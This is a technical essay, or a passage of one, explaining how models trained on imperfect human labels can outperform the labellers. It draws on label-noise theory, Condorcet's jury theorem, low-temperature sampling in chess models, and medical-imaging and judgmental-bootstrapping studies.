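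A network like this performs as if one randomly chosen reader had labelled each new image. In the example of 1,000 images, it would be right about 86.25% of the time, as a single reader is, rather than 95%. The nearest-neighbour method shows why. A program that copies the label of the single most similar training image also copies any individual error in that label, but if it combines the labels of 51 similar images, most of the individual errors cancel.

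Nakkiran and Bansal found that the effect disappeared when they stopped training early, before the network had fitted the wrong labels. It also did not appear in a simpler network that could not reliably distinguish cats from dogs and so could not treat cats differently. This probably explains why Drory and colleagues found outputs that matched the share of each label among similar images. The average-reader result applies to a network that has learned the patterns in the labels without memorising individual labels. Some students do not fit even those patterns.

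### When most readers are right

Choosing the likeliest label gives the correct answer only if most readers are right about that kind of image. Computer scientists have studied this condition as the problem of learning with label noise. In 1988 Angluin and Laird analysed the case in which every label has the same chance of being wrong. Let η be the true probability of disease given the image and ρ the probability of a wrong label. The share of positive labels is then *q* = (1 − ρ)η + ρ(1 − η), which rearranges to

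*q* − ½ = (1 − 2ρ)(η − ½).

As long as ρ is below 0.5, *q* is on the same side of 0.5 as η, and the most likely label does not change. Errors move *q* closer to 0.5. If η is 0.9 and 40% of labels are wrong, *q* is only 0.58, and the network needs far more labels to establish that *q* is above 0.5.

Real readers are wrong more often on some images than on others. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) let the error rate vary from image to image and prove that the best classifier stays the same if the rate is below one half on every image. They also prove that a model's error above the best achievable is at most 1/(1 − 2ρ) times its excess error in predicting the readers' labels, where ρ is now the highest error rate on any image. If ρ is 40%, this factor is five.

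This protection applies only to a cut-off of 0.5. If developers want to flag every image with a true probability of disease above *t*, Menon and colleagues show that the cut-off on the probability of a positive label has to be *t* + ρ(1 − 2*t*). For *t* = 0.2, it is 0.26 on images where readers err 10% of the time and 0.38 on images where they err 30% of the time. Developers who see only the labels can't tell which error rate applies to which image. The cut-off of 0.2 in the earlier example worked because we knew which images were diseased. In practice, developers would need better labels for at least some images to choose it.

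Menon and colleagues also give conditions under which the labels rank images in the right order, so that training for a high AUC still works. Roughly, readers must err most often on borderline images and less often as cases become clearer. This is plausible for many findings, but it fails for a disease that readers nearly always miss.

*Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) lets the error rate depend on both the image and the true answer. If each image has one definite answer, the paper's condition again requires readers to be right more than half the time on it. If the image leaves the answer open, errors in one direction can change which label is more common even when error rates are well below half. Suppose 60% of patients with a certain shadow on their X-ray have pneumonia. Readers also know the patients' history, so they miss only 30% of those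 who have it and wrongly diagnose 10% of those who don't. The share of positive labels is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46, so the model will predict "no pneumonia" although "pneumonia" is the better guess from the image alone.

The learning method also matters. Cannings and colleagues prove that nearest-neighbour methods, if they consult enough neighbours, approach the best possible accuracy as the data grow, even when up to half the labels are wrong at random. Linear discriminant analysis, an older method that fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class, usually doesn't unless the two classes are equally common. In their simulation, where one class made up 10% of the cases and 30% of the labels were wrong, its error rate stayed above the best possible rate of 7.0% however many cases they added. More data can't correct a method that is too rigid to fit the average reader, but large neural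 networks are flexible enough to avoid this failure.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The same threshold of one half appears in the oldest theorem about majority voting. In 1785 the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet considered jurors who choose between two verdicts and are each independently right with probability *p*. For an odd number *n* of jurors, the probability that the majority is right is

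the sum, over every *k* greater than *n*/2, of C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* jurors out of *n*. If each juror is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the figures are 25% and 2%.

In *Jury theorems*, Spiekermann distinguishes two conclusions that such theorems typically reach. One is that larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones or single individuals. The other is that the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group becomes huge. A network trained on ample labels corresponds to the huge group, with a separate jury for each kind of image. In the example, the juries for normal images and plain disease are almost certain to be right. The jury for subtle disease is almost certain to be wrong because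 its members are right only 30% of the time, even though the readers' average accuracy across all images is 86.25%.

Condorcet's result also requires the jurors' errors to be independent. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List argue that this requires the true state of the world to be the latest common cause of all the votes. That condition fails in courtrooms and many expert panels. When several readers label the same X-ray, the latest common cause is the image, and a rib that hides the tumour from one reader hides it from the others too. Their answers may be independent given the image, but then, as readers are added, the majority answer converges on what readers typically say about that image, whether or not it is true.

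Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, see a fundamental tension between the two premises, voters' independence and their competence. For example, medical readers become more accurate by learning from the same textbooks and teachers, but they can also learn the same mistakes from them.

### Why sampling cannot beat the best expert

A diagnostic model usually applies a cut-off to its probabilities, but a language model normally picks its next word at random according to its own. This difference determines whether averaging can help.

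Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, use the title word for a model that performs better than the best of the experts who produced its training data. In their theory, *k* experts label inputs from the same source, each input going to one expert at random, and the learner has unlimited data. Cross-entropy training then produces the average of the experts' probabilities,

*f̄*(*y*|*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ *f*ᵢ(*y*|*x*),

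where *f*ᵢ(*y*|*x*) is the probability that expert *i* gives answer *y* to input *x*. Suppose each answer earns some reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and write *R*(*f*) for the average reward of answers drawn at random from *f*. This average is linear in the probabilities, so

*R*(*f̄*) = (1/*k*) Σ *R*(*f*ᵢ) ≤ the highest *R*(*f*ᵢ).

A model that samples from the averaged distribution is exactly as accurate as the experts are on average, so it cannot beat the best of them. In the example of 1,000 images, it would score 86.25%, the same as the network that memorised its labels.

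Developers can change this by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draws are. At temperature τ, a language model in effect raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a chess model gives three moves probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first move's probability rises to 0.47 at a temperature of 0.5 and to about 0.90 at 0.1. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always chooses the most likely move, which amounts to a vote among the experts. Zhang and colleagues prove that sampling at a low enough temperature beats the best expert if and only if always choosing the most likely answer does.

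The vote can succeed even if only one expert knows the answer. Suppose there are 20 possible answers and ten experts. Each expert knows a different one of ten topics and guesses at random on the other nine. On any question, averaging the experts' answer distributions gives the right answer a probability of 0.145 and each wrong answer 0.045. Always choosing the most likely answer is then right every time, whereas each expert is always right on one topic and rarely right on the others. This works only if the guesses are scattered, because nine experts who favoured the same wrong answer would outvote the one who knew the right one.

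### The chess experiment

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on chess games played by people on the website Lichess, whose records for January to October 2023 contain about a billion games. Each network had about 50 million parameters and learned to predict the next character in a written record of the moves, without being given the rules or a picture of the board. One network learned only from games by players rated up to 1000 on the site's scale, another from players rated up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. The researchers then estimated each network's rating by having it play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three reduced levels of strength.

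At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached ratings of about 1500, well above any of those players. They surpassed the players only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating.

Zhang and colleagues also used 100 games by the first network to examine where the improvement came from. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the network's estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 points in some. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. This fits their account that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, the sensible move remains the most popular.

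Zhang and colleagues link the third network's failure to less varied training data. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, players rated up to 1500 chose more similar moves than players rated up to 1300, whose moves were more alike than those of players rated up to 1000. The researchers suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. The better players may therefore share more of their remaining errors.

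That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. It comes from only three training sets, and the measure of variety covers mainly openings and endgames, because most positions after about the sixteenth move occur only once in the data. Players can also agree because they have all found the right move, so a fall in variety does not by itself show that they share errors. The main result is more secure, because changing the temperature did not change the network or its training data. Zhang and colleagues stress that this result shows the model removing errors and is not evidence that it can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

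### Specialists and longer tasks

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended this work to experts who differ in what they know and what they write about. They built a network of facts about fictional people and places, gave simulated experts partly false versions of it, and trained a small language model on paragraphs generated by those experts. With 100 experts, each correct on only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when it always chose the likeliest answer. When it sampled answers at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed near 20%. The correct answer could be the likeliest even though few experts gave it, because the wrong answers were spread over many alternatives. A yes-or-no diagnosis has only one wrong answer, so 20% accuracy would mean that 80% of readers agreed on it.

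Abreu and colleagues recognise that people who know little about a subject often share misconceptions, which would defeat a vote. The model can still outperform every expert if people write mostly about what they know. For two experts *a* and *b*, they prove that this requires

E[(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ)(*g*ₐ − *g*ᵦ)] > 0,

where *r* is an expert's expected reward on a question, *g* is the probability that this expert supplied the training example, and E is the average over test questions. The better expert on a question must therefore tend to be the one who supplied the data on it. In simulations with enough experts, accuracy was nearly perfect even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, and it rose as the experts kept more closely to their own subjects.

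If images are assigned to readers at random, the model learns the average of all the readers, but that may not be the best average to learn. If chest radiologists label most of the chest scans and neuroradiologists most of the brain scans, the model will learn mainly from the people who know each kind of image best.

Abreu and colleagues also tested questions that required two facts known to different experts, so neither a single expert nor a vote among them could produce the answer. The model answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for guesses based on how often the facts' parts occurred together. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it got more than 60% right.

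Random errors are harder to remove in tasks with many steps. If an expert errs on 10% of steps, only about one in 200 demonstrations of a 50-step task will be free of errors. In most of the others, an early mistake leads to a situation that never arises in a perfect performance, so the data contain few examples of what to do after a long run of correct steps. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues prove in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) that a learner who copies fixed records of such an expert may need a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with the length of the task. The growth is much slower if the learner attempts the task and the same imperfect expert provides the next step in each situation it reaches. In their experiments on long sums and school mathematics problems, the second approach did much better when the expert was unreliable. Labelling an image takes only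 one step, so a diagnostic model does not face this difficulty.

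## Evidence that individual errors cancel

Several things besides cancelling errors can make a model more accurate than the people who labelled its images. It gives the same answer every time it processes the same image, and its developers may have combined several networks or used better labels than a single reader's. To show that cancellation is responsible, researchers have to change the labels and keep everything else the same. This is easiest when they know the correct labels and add the errors themselves.

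### Handwritten digits with wrong labels

Guan and colleagues ran such an experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits with reliable labels. They trained a simple network on 50,000 images, used 10,000 more to choose its settings and tested it on another 10,000. Before training, they changed a share of the labels at random to one of the other nine digits. Each mislabelled image kept the same wrong label throughout the experiment, so repeated training on it could not average the error away. Only other images of the same digit could correct it.

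When trained on correct labels, the network misread 1.01% of the test digits. It misread 2.29% when half the training labels were wrong, and only 8.23% when 80% were wrong.

The network could tolerate so many errors because they were spread over nine wrong answers. When 80% of the labels are wrong, 20% of the images of a seven are still labeled "seven", while each of the other nine digits is the label on only 8.9%. When 90% are wrong, all ten digits are equally likely, so the correct label is no longer the most common one. Guan and colleagues found that the network's error rate rose steeply only once the labels were extremely unreliable.

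This is the clearest evidence for cancellation, since only the labels changed and the test labels were correct. But the errors were much simpler than those of doctors, which cluster on difficult images. Guan and colleagues limit their conclusion to random errors. Drory and colleagues show why that limit is necessary with an experiment in which similar digits all received the same wrong label.

The preprint and the published paper give the same error rates, although they describe the network's layers differently. In a footnote to the preprint, Guan and colleagues say they chose the network's settings for the case with 80% wrong labels. Settings chosen for correct labels would have brought the error rate below 1.01%, so wrong labels reduce accuracy somewhat more than the published figures suggest.

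*Deep neural network to locate and segment brain tumors* (Mitchell, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2008 experiment by Sheng and colleagues that had already shown this effect. A model trained on labels that were 70% accurate was 90% accurate on perfectly labelled test cases, and a model trained on labels that were 80% accurate was nearly perfect.

### How much an unreliable label is worth

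Guan and colleagues also estimated how many unreliable labels are worth one correct label. They used mutual information, which measures how much a label reduces uncertainty about the true answer. With ten equally common digits, the uncertainty before seeing the label is log 10, or 2.30 using natural logarithms. A label that is always correct removes all of it. If a share ρ of the labels is wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the other nine digits, a label removes only

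*I* = log 10 + (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ) + ρ log(ρ/9).

For ρ = 0.8, *I* is 0.044. Guan and colleagues' rule is that a set of unreliable labels is as useful as *I*/2.30 times as many correct ones, so 60,000 of these labels should be as useful as 60,000 × 0.044/2.30 ≈ 1,148 correct ones. In practice, they needed about 1,000 correct labels to get similar results. The network trained on only 50,000 images, so the fairer prediction is about 960, which is even closer to 1,000.

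The table adds the value that the same formula gives when half the labels are wrong.

| Labels that are wrong | Share of labels on each wrong digit | Network's test error | Correct labels that 60,000 are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.01% | 60,000 |
| 50% | 5.6% | 2.29% | about 13,300 |
| 80% | 8.9% | 8.23% | about 1,150 |

The rule helps explain why it can make sense to have only one reader label each image. Suppose a disease is present in half the images and each reader is wrong 20% of the time, at random. By the same calculation for two answers, a single label is worth 0.28 of a correct one. A majority vote of three readers is right 89.6% of the time and is worth 0.52 of a correct label. If each of the three labels a different image instead, their labels are worth 0.83 of a correct label in total. So when images are plentiful and readers are scarce, having each reader label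 different images is better for training, provided that the rule holds for such labels.

It does not hold for shared errors. If every reader called each 3 an 8 and each 8 a 3, the labels would have the highest possible mutual information with the true digits, because anyone who knew about the swap could reverse it. But a network trained on those labels would misread every 3 and every 8.

### Bone age

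A child's bone age measures how mature the skeleton is. Doctors estimate it by comparing an X-ray of the hand with an atlas of typical hands at different ages. There is no separate test for it, so Martin, Calder and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy and self-validation of automated bone age determination*, define the true bone age of an image as the average rating that very many experts would give it using the atlas. By this definition, a rater's error is entirely individual. If the usual explanation is right, a model trained on enough single ratings should come closer to the true bone age than a single rater.

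Martin and colleagues tested whether individual errors cancel using BoneXpert, a program that more than 200 hospitals use. Its developers trained it on about 24,000 X-rays, nearly all rated for bone age only once. The test set was 200 other X-rays from the Radiological Society of North America, each with six independent ratings. Ratings of the same image had a standard deviation of 0.68 years.

BoneXpert's typical error against the average of the six ratings was 0.45 years (the root mean square, which gives large errors extra weight). Some of this is error in the average itself, because six raters are only a small sample of all experts. Martin and colleagues estimate that part at 0.31 years. Unrelated errors add up as squares, so they calculate BoneXpert's own error as

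√(0.45² − 0.31²) = 0.33 years.

This calculation contains a small mistake, because 0.68 divided by √6 is 0.28, not 0.31. Correcting it would raise BoneXpert's error to 0.35 years. With either figure, its error is about half that of a single rater in the test set and lower than the 0.52 years that Martin and colleagues estimate for the more accurate raters at a hospital in Tübingen, Germany.

Three experts re-rated the 121 X-rays, out of 8,250 from Tübingen, on which BoneXpert and the original rating differed by more than 1.8 years. They saw neither answer. BoneXpert was closer to their average in 103 cases. The original rating was off by more than 1.5 years in 72 cases, and BoneXpert in six. These X-rays were part of the training set, so training had pushed BoneXpert towards the original ratings, including the inaccurate ones. The other ratings in the set evidently outweighed those, as we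 would expect if individual errors cancel.

The three experts co-wrote the paper, and another co-author works for the company that makes BoneXpert, but given the blinding, neither fact can easily explain such a large difference. A more serious problem is that BoneXpert also reduces error by estimating the age of up to 21 bones in the hand separately and averaging the results, which raters find tedious to do. This averaging would help even if the training labels were perfect.

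Other models did nearly as well without this step. In 2017 the Radiological Society of North America published 14,036 X-rays with one rating each and invited teams to train models on them. According to Martin and colleagues, the best five of the 48 entrants were off by an average of 4.3 to 4.5 months on the 200 test images, compared with 4.1 months for BoneXpert. If a rater's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.68 years, the average error of a single rating is about 6.5 months. Several teams therefore beat the typical rater with models trained on one rating per X-ray. Networks of this kind usually process the hand as a whole.

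Combining models can also reduce error without any change in the labels. Radiology Business' *In concert* reports that Ian Pan and colleagues lowered the average error from 4.55 to 3.79 months by combining entries to the same competition. Averaging several networks removes some of the errors peculiar to each, much as averaging several readers removes some of theirs. When a combined model beats its readers, part of its lead may therefore come from averaging the networks.

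The model's advantage also depends on which readers it is compared with. AuntMinnie's *Deep learning shows promise for bone age assessment* reports a comparison on 200 X-rays between a neural network and four human ratings, one from the original clinical report and three from the researchers. The network, which was trained on clinical reports, did better than the clinical report and one of the researchers, but did not differ significantly from the other two. In theory, we would expect this result if those two had smaller individual errors than the people who wrote the reports, although 200 images may also be too few to reveal a small difference.

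Some comparisons of bone-age programs measure consistency more than accuracy. *A critical comparative study of the performance of three AI-assisted programs* reported an average standard deviation of 0.52 years for the estimates of three programs and 0.62 years for those of three expert readers. Programs would agree with one another whether they had learned to predict the average reader's estimate or had learned the same mistakes.

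### Outlines of tumours and cells

Many medical models mark the area that a tumour or organ occupies, a task called segmentation. Each small block of the scan, or voxel, gets a yes-or-no label, so one outline supplies many labels. These labels are not independent, because someone who misjudges the edge of a tumour will mislabel a strip of neighbouring voxels.

Mitchell and colleagues trained a model on 641 MRI scans on which technicians had outlined brain tumours, and tested it on 100 others. Twenty neuroradiologists then scored the technicians' and the model's outlines from 0 to 10. They saw the two outlines for each scan side by side, in random order and without knowing which was which. Each neuroradiologist judged 20 scans, for a total of 400 comparisons, four per scan.

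The model's outlines scored 7.31 on average and the technicians' 6.97. The scoring sheet described 6 as a good match and 8 as a very good one, so both averages were between good and very good. The difference of 0.34 points is small, but Mitchell and colleagues calculate that it would almost never arise by chance (*p* < 0.00007). The 400 comparisons are somewhat weaker evidence than 400 independent ones would be, because they cover only 100 scans.

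The main strength of this study is its choice of judges. Neuroradiologists have more expertise than the technicians who drew the outlines, and they judged each outline against the scan itself. The overlap between the model's and the technicians' outlines averaged 0.87, where 1 means identical. Overlap could not have shown which outline was better, because a model that scored 1 would have copied every mistake the technicians made.

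The study provides less evidence about why the model did better. Its developers combined five networks, which can improve accuracy even when the labels stay the same. Review and merging had also removed some individual errors from the labels before training. A supervisor reviewed every outline, and each set of images had 1.6 outlines on average. The researchers took a majority vote on each voxel when a scan had more than two outlines, and kept only the area both technicians had marked when it had exactly two. Keeping only the shared area removes stray marks outside the tumour but also discards any part of the tumour that one technician missed, so it tends to make the outlines too small. That error would not cancel, because it is in the same direction on every scan with two outlines.

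Mitchell and colleagues show four of the test scans, chosen because the two outlines differed most in shape or in score. On one, the technician marked bright areas around the brain's fluid-filled spaces, but the model left them out. Such areas usually indicate disease of the small blood vessels rather than a tumour. On another, the technician did not mark the bright core of the tumour, but the model included it. Both look like individual errors that disappeared in training, and the second is probably a lapse, since technicians know to mark the core.

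The model did less well on the other two scans. In one, it missed large bright areas that the technician had marked, so not all of its errors came from that technician. In the other, both the model and the technician left out areas that had brightened after the injection of contrast dye. All the technicians may share this error, because they learned the same detailed rules for deciding which bright areas to include, and a gap in those rules could affect all their work. But with only one technician's outline, we cannot tell whether the others would have left out the same areas.

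A direct test would train the same five networks on equal numbers of outlines, once from a single technician and once from many. If the networks trained on many technicians' outlines did better, neither combining networks nor the amount of data could explain the difference.

*VASCilia is an open-source, deep learning-based tool for 3D analysis* provides a smaller comparison, on microscope images of the hair cells of the inner ear. Five people had annotated the dataset. The researchers compared two annotators with each other and with the model on 47 bundles of the cells' tiny hairs, all from one stack of images. Each score was the volume two outlines share divided by the total volume they cover. The annotators scored 0.70 with each other, while the model scored 0.74 with one and 0.76 with the other.

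A model that has learned the average outline should match each annotator more closely than the annotators match each other, because its outline does not add another person's individual error. However, all three scores would stay high even if the model and both annotators left out the same faint hairs. The result suggests that individual errors cancel, but it does not show that the model is more accurate.

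*Semi-supervised Label Generation for 3D Multi-modal MRI Bone Tumor Segmentation* compares two models with each other rather than a model with its labellers. One was apparently trained on experts' outlines and the other on outlines made with AI help. Three experts who did not know which model was which preferred the second in 109 of 180 judgements. This would fit the theory if the AI-assisted outlines contained fewer individual errors. But when the researchers took a majority vote on each scan, the second model was preferred on 37 of 60 scans, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 9% of the time if the two models were equally good.

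### Heart function

The most realistic evidence comes from a clinical trial, *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023). It studied the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. Doctors use it to decide, for example, whether a patient needs an implanted defibrillator. Ordinarily, a sonographer (an ultrasound technician) traces the chamber on the video and a cardiologist checks the result.

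The trial used 3,495 ultrasound examinations from Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. A program made the first assessment of about half, chosen at random, and 25 sonographers assessed the rest. Ten cardiologists then corrected the tracings without knowing whether the program or a sonographer had made them. They guessed the source correctly in 32.3% of cases, wrongly in 24.2%, and were unsure in the rest, so their attitude to AI is unlikely to have affected the result much.

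| Cardiologists' final assessment | After the program | After a sonographer |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the first assessment by more than 5 points | 16.8% | 27.2% |
| Average change to the first assessment | 2.79 points | 3.77 points |
| Moved the patient across the 35% line used for defibrillators | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Average difference from an earlier cardiologist's reading | 6.29 points | 7.23 points |

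The last row matters because people tend to stay close to a number they have just seen. The cardiologists' final figures were much closer to the first assessment than to the figures other cardiologists had recorded for the same examinations in routine care, which He et al. attribute to anchoring. The program's advantage fell from 26% to 13% when measured against those earlier readings.

Averaging could produce results like these. Suppose the individual errors of sonographers and cardiologists are unrelated and have the same standard deviation, *d*. The difference between a sonographer's reading and a cardiologist's then has a standard deviation of √2 × *d*, because both readings contain an individual error. A program that gives the average reading has no individual error, so the standard deviation of the difference falls to *d*, a reduction of 29%. The observed reduction of 26% is close,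 though anchoring affected both groups and the match may be a coincidence.

The calculation gives the same answer whatever the size of the shared error. If cardiologists and sonographers all overestimated the ejection fraction by ten points, the estimates of a program that did the same would still need fewer corrections than the sonographers' estimates. The trial had no independent measurement of the heart, such as an MRI scan, so it shows that cardiologists agreed more with the program, not that the program was more accurate.

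The trial also did not compare the program with the people whose labels trained it. The program was trained on 144,184 videos recorded at Stanford. An earlier version was trained on measurements that sonographers and cardiologists there made during routine care, and the labels for the larger set probably came from the same kind of work. If cardiologists had corrected many of these labels, the program would have been trained by better-informed people than the sonographers in the trial. It could then agree with cardiologists more than those sonographers did, even if individual errors did not cancel.

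Another possible advantage is that a program can measure every heartbeat in a video. Guidelines recommend measuring several beats, but people usually trace only one to save time. Averaging several beats reduces the effect of both natural variation between beats and tracing errors. This advantage probably mattered less in the trial, because He and colleagues had the program show the cardiologists a tracing of only one beat, so that its work would look like a sonographer's.

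The results for poor-quality videos are harder to explain by averaging. Cardiologists made larger corrections to sonographers' assessments of these videos than of clearer ones, which suggests that individual errors were larger. A program that had learned the average reading should therefore have had at least as great an advantage on the poor-quality videos. But the average correction was 4.22 points for the program's assessments and 4.27 for sonographers', compared with 2.45 and 3.53 on videos of adequate quality. There were only 648 poor-quality examinations, and the uncertainty was about one point either way, so the program may still have had an advantage of the usual size. It may also have made more errors of its own when the image was unclear.

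## A model trained on a single reader

If one radiologist labels every training image, the model learns his habits but can avoid his lapses. Suppose he reports a certain overlap of ribs as a nodule eight times out of ten. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model will call every such image a nodule. If he misses an obvious nodule one time in ten because he is tired, the model will report obvious nodules every time. Avoiding lapses could make the model a good deal more accurate than he is, since lapses far outweighed lasting habits in Swensson's chest-film experiment.

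Psychologists tested this idea long before neural networks could read X-rays. They fitted a simple formula to one expert's judgements and then used it in place of the expert. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, credits the psychologist Robyn Dawes with naming the method "bootstrapping". The name suggests that experts can lift themselves by their own bootstraps. Statisticians use the word for something else, so many writers call this method judgmental bootstrapping.

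### Models of 29 psychologists

The best-known study, *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970), uses the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists. Each psychologist rated 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, based on each patient's 11 scores from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed every patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic, and the study used these diagnoses as the reference standard.

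For each psychologist, Goldberg built a linear model, which multiplies each of the 11 scores by a weight and adds up the results. He chose the weights that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses. He then measured the accuracy of the psychologists and the models by correlating their ratings with the diagnoses. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect one.

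Of the 29 models, 25 (86%) were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. The typical psychologist had an accuracy of 0.28 and the typical model 0.31. The largest gain from using a model instead of its psychologist was 0.07, and the largest loss was 0.01. Most models also beat their psychologists on new patients. The share was 86% when Goldberg fitted the models to half the patients and tested them on the other half, and 72% when he fitted them to only 86 patients.

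These gains were small compared with the error that remained. The best weighted sum of the same 11 scores, fitted to the diagnoses, reached 0.46. Imitating a typical psychologist therefore closed 0.03 of the 0.18 gap between that psychologist and the best weighted sum. The other 0.15 came from the psychologists' choice of weights, which the models copied. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists gave 0.35, better than the typical model, as we would expect if averaging cancels some habits as well as lapses.

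Goldberg quotes a 1965 book by Cronbach and Gleser that had predicted this pattern. They expected a formula to correct for fluctuations in a judge's attention and, if based on several judges, for their individual peculiarities. But it would keep any misconceptions the judges shared. This is essentially the usual explanation of how an imaging model can beat its readers.

### The lens model equation

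Goldberg used the lens model equation to work out when the model should win. The equation treats both the truth and the judge's ratings as depending on the same cues, which in his study were the 11 scores:

judge's accuracy = *G*·*R*ₑ·*R*ₛ + *C*·√(1 − *R*ₑ²)·√(1 − *R*ₛ²)

accuracy of the judge's linear model = *G*·*R*ₑ

- *R*ₑ is the correlation between the truth and the best weighted sum of the cues for predicting it.
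- *R*ₛ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the linear model of that judge.
- *G* is the correlation between the two weighted sums, so it measures how good the judge's weights are.
- *C* is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained in the truth and in the judge's ratings.

The equation comes from splitting both the truth and the ratings into a best weighted sum of the cues and a remainder. If the truth and the ratings each have a variance of 1, the weighted sums have standard deviations *R*ₑ and *R*ₛ, and the remainders have standard deviations √(1 − *R*ₑ²) and √(1 − *R*ₛ²). The first term of the judge's accuracy comes from the two sums and the second from the two remainders. Pairing a sum with a remainder adds nothing, because fitting the weights leaves each remainder uncorrelated with every cue. The model drops the judge's remainder, so its accuracy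 is *G*·*R*ₑ.

Suppose *G* = 0.8, *R*ₑ = 0.6 and *R*ₛ = 0.7. The model's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If *C* is 0, the judge's accuracy is only 0.48 × 0.7 = 0.34. If *C* is 0.3, the second term adds 0.3 × 0.80 × 0.71 = 0.17, which raises the judge's accuracy to 0.51, above the model's. The two are equally accurate when *C* is about 0.25.

The judge's remainder contains both lapses and any consistent rule that a weighted sum can't express, such as ignoring one score unless another is high. Lapses are unrelated to the truth, so they pull *C* towards zero. If *C* is well above zero, the remainder contains real knowledge, and the model loses accuracy by discarding it.

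Both effects appear in Goldberg's averages, which were *G* = 0.68, *R*ₑ = 0.46, *R*ₛ = 0.77 and *C* = 0.08. Using the psychologists' weights consistently raised accuracy by 0.072, while discarding their remainders lowered it by 0.046, for a net gain of about 0.03. For the average of all 29 psychologists' ratings, *R*ₛ was 0.89 and *C* was 0.13. Averaging had already cancelled most lapses, so a model gained less from consistency, and its accuracy was 0.33, compared with 0.35 for the average itself.

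A model can also be less accurate than its reader because its formula has the wrong form. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes describes the only published exception he knew of to the success of bootstrapping. Libby had asked 43 loan officers to judge which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly on average, and their linear models 72%. Goldberg noticed that many of the financial ratios the officers had used were highly skewed. When he rescaled the ratios and rebuilt the models, 72% of the models were more accurate than the officers they were based on.

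### Random weights

Dawes also questioned why the models win. He and Corrigan built 10,000 linear models for each of five tasks. They set the sign of each weight so that the cue counted in the right direction, and chose its size at random. The table shows the average correlation with the truth.

| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
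| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| The same grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Value of an ellipse under an invented rule | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Random weights beat the judges on four tasks and tied on the fifth. On three tasks, they did at least as well as the models of the judges. Random weights work because different weighted sums of the same cues tend to give similar answers. For example, if *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated and have the same variance, *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* have a correlation of 0.80.

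If almost any weights of the right sign work well enough, the success of a model of a judge is poor evidence that it has separated a good strategy from the judge's noise. But as Dawes points out, a random model is as consistent as a model of the judge, because it uses the same weights for every case. His comparison therefore casts doubt on the value of the judges' weights, but it doesn't show how much inconsistency reduced the judges' accuracy.

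Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, separated the two. They used three sets of hiring assessments, covering 847 candidates for management jobs. Psychologists had scored each candidate on seven qualities and then given an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel compared these overall ratings with supervisors' later ratings of job performance. They also combined the seven scores using random positive weights, either the same for all candidates or redrawn for each one, and repeated each simulation 10,000 times.

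| Correlation with job performance | First set | Second set | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Same random weights for everyone (average) | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| New random weights for each candidate (average) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

Changing the weights from one candidate to the next halved the accuracy, although the weights came from the same range. Random weights that stayed the same for every candidate beat the psychologists in 77% of the simulations on the first set and in all of them on the other two. This is good evidence that inconsistency reduces accuracy, but weaker evidence about lapses by individual psychologists. Each set combined ratings from 23 to 30 psychologists, most of whom rated few candidates, so some of the inconsistency may be between people with different habits. The psychologists could also have scored poorly because they consistently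 relied on something irrelevant.

The random models also relied on human expertise, because someone had to choose the cues and know whether each one predicted a higher or lower outcome. Dawes argues that experts are good at this but bad at combining the cues.

### How often the models win

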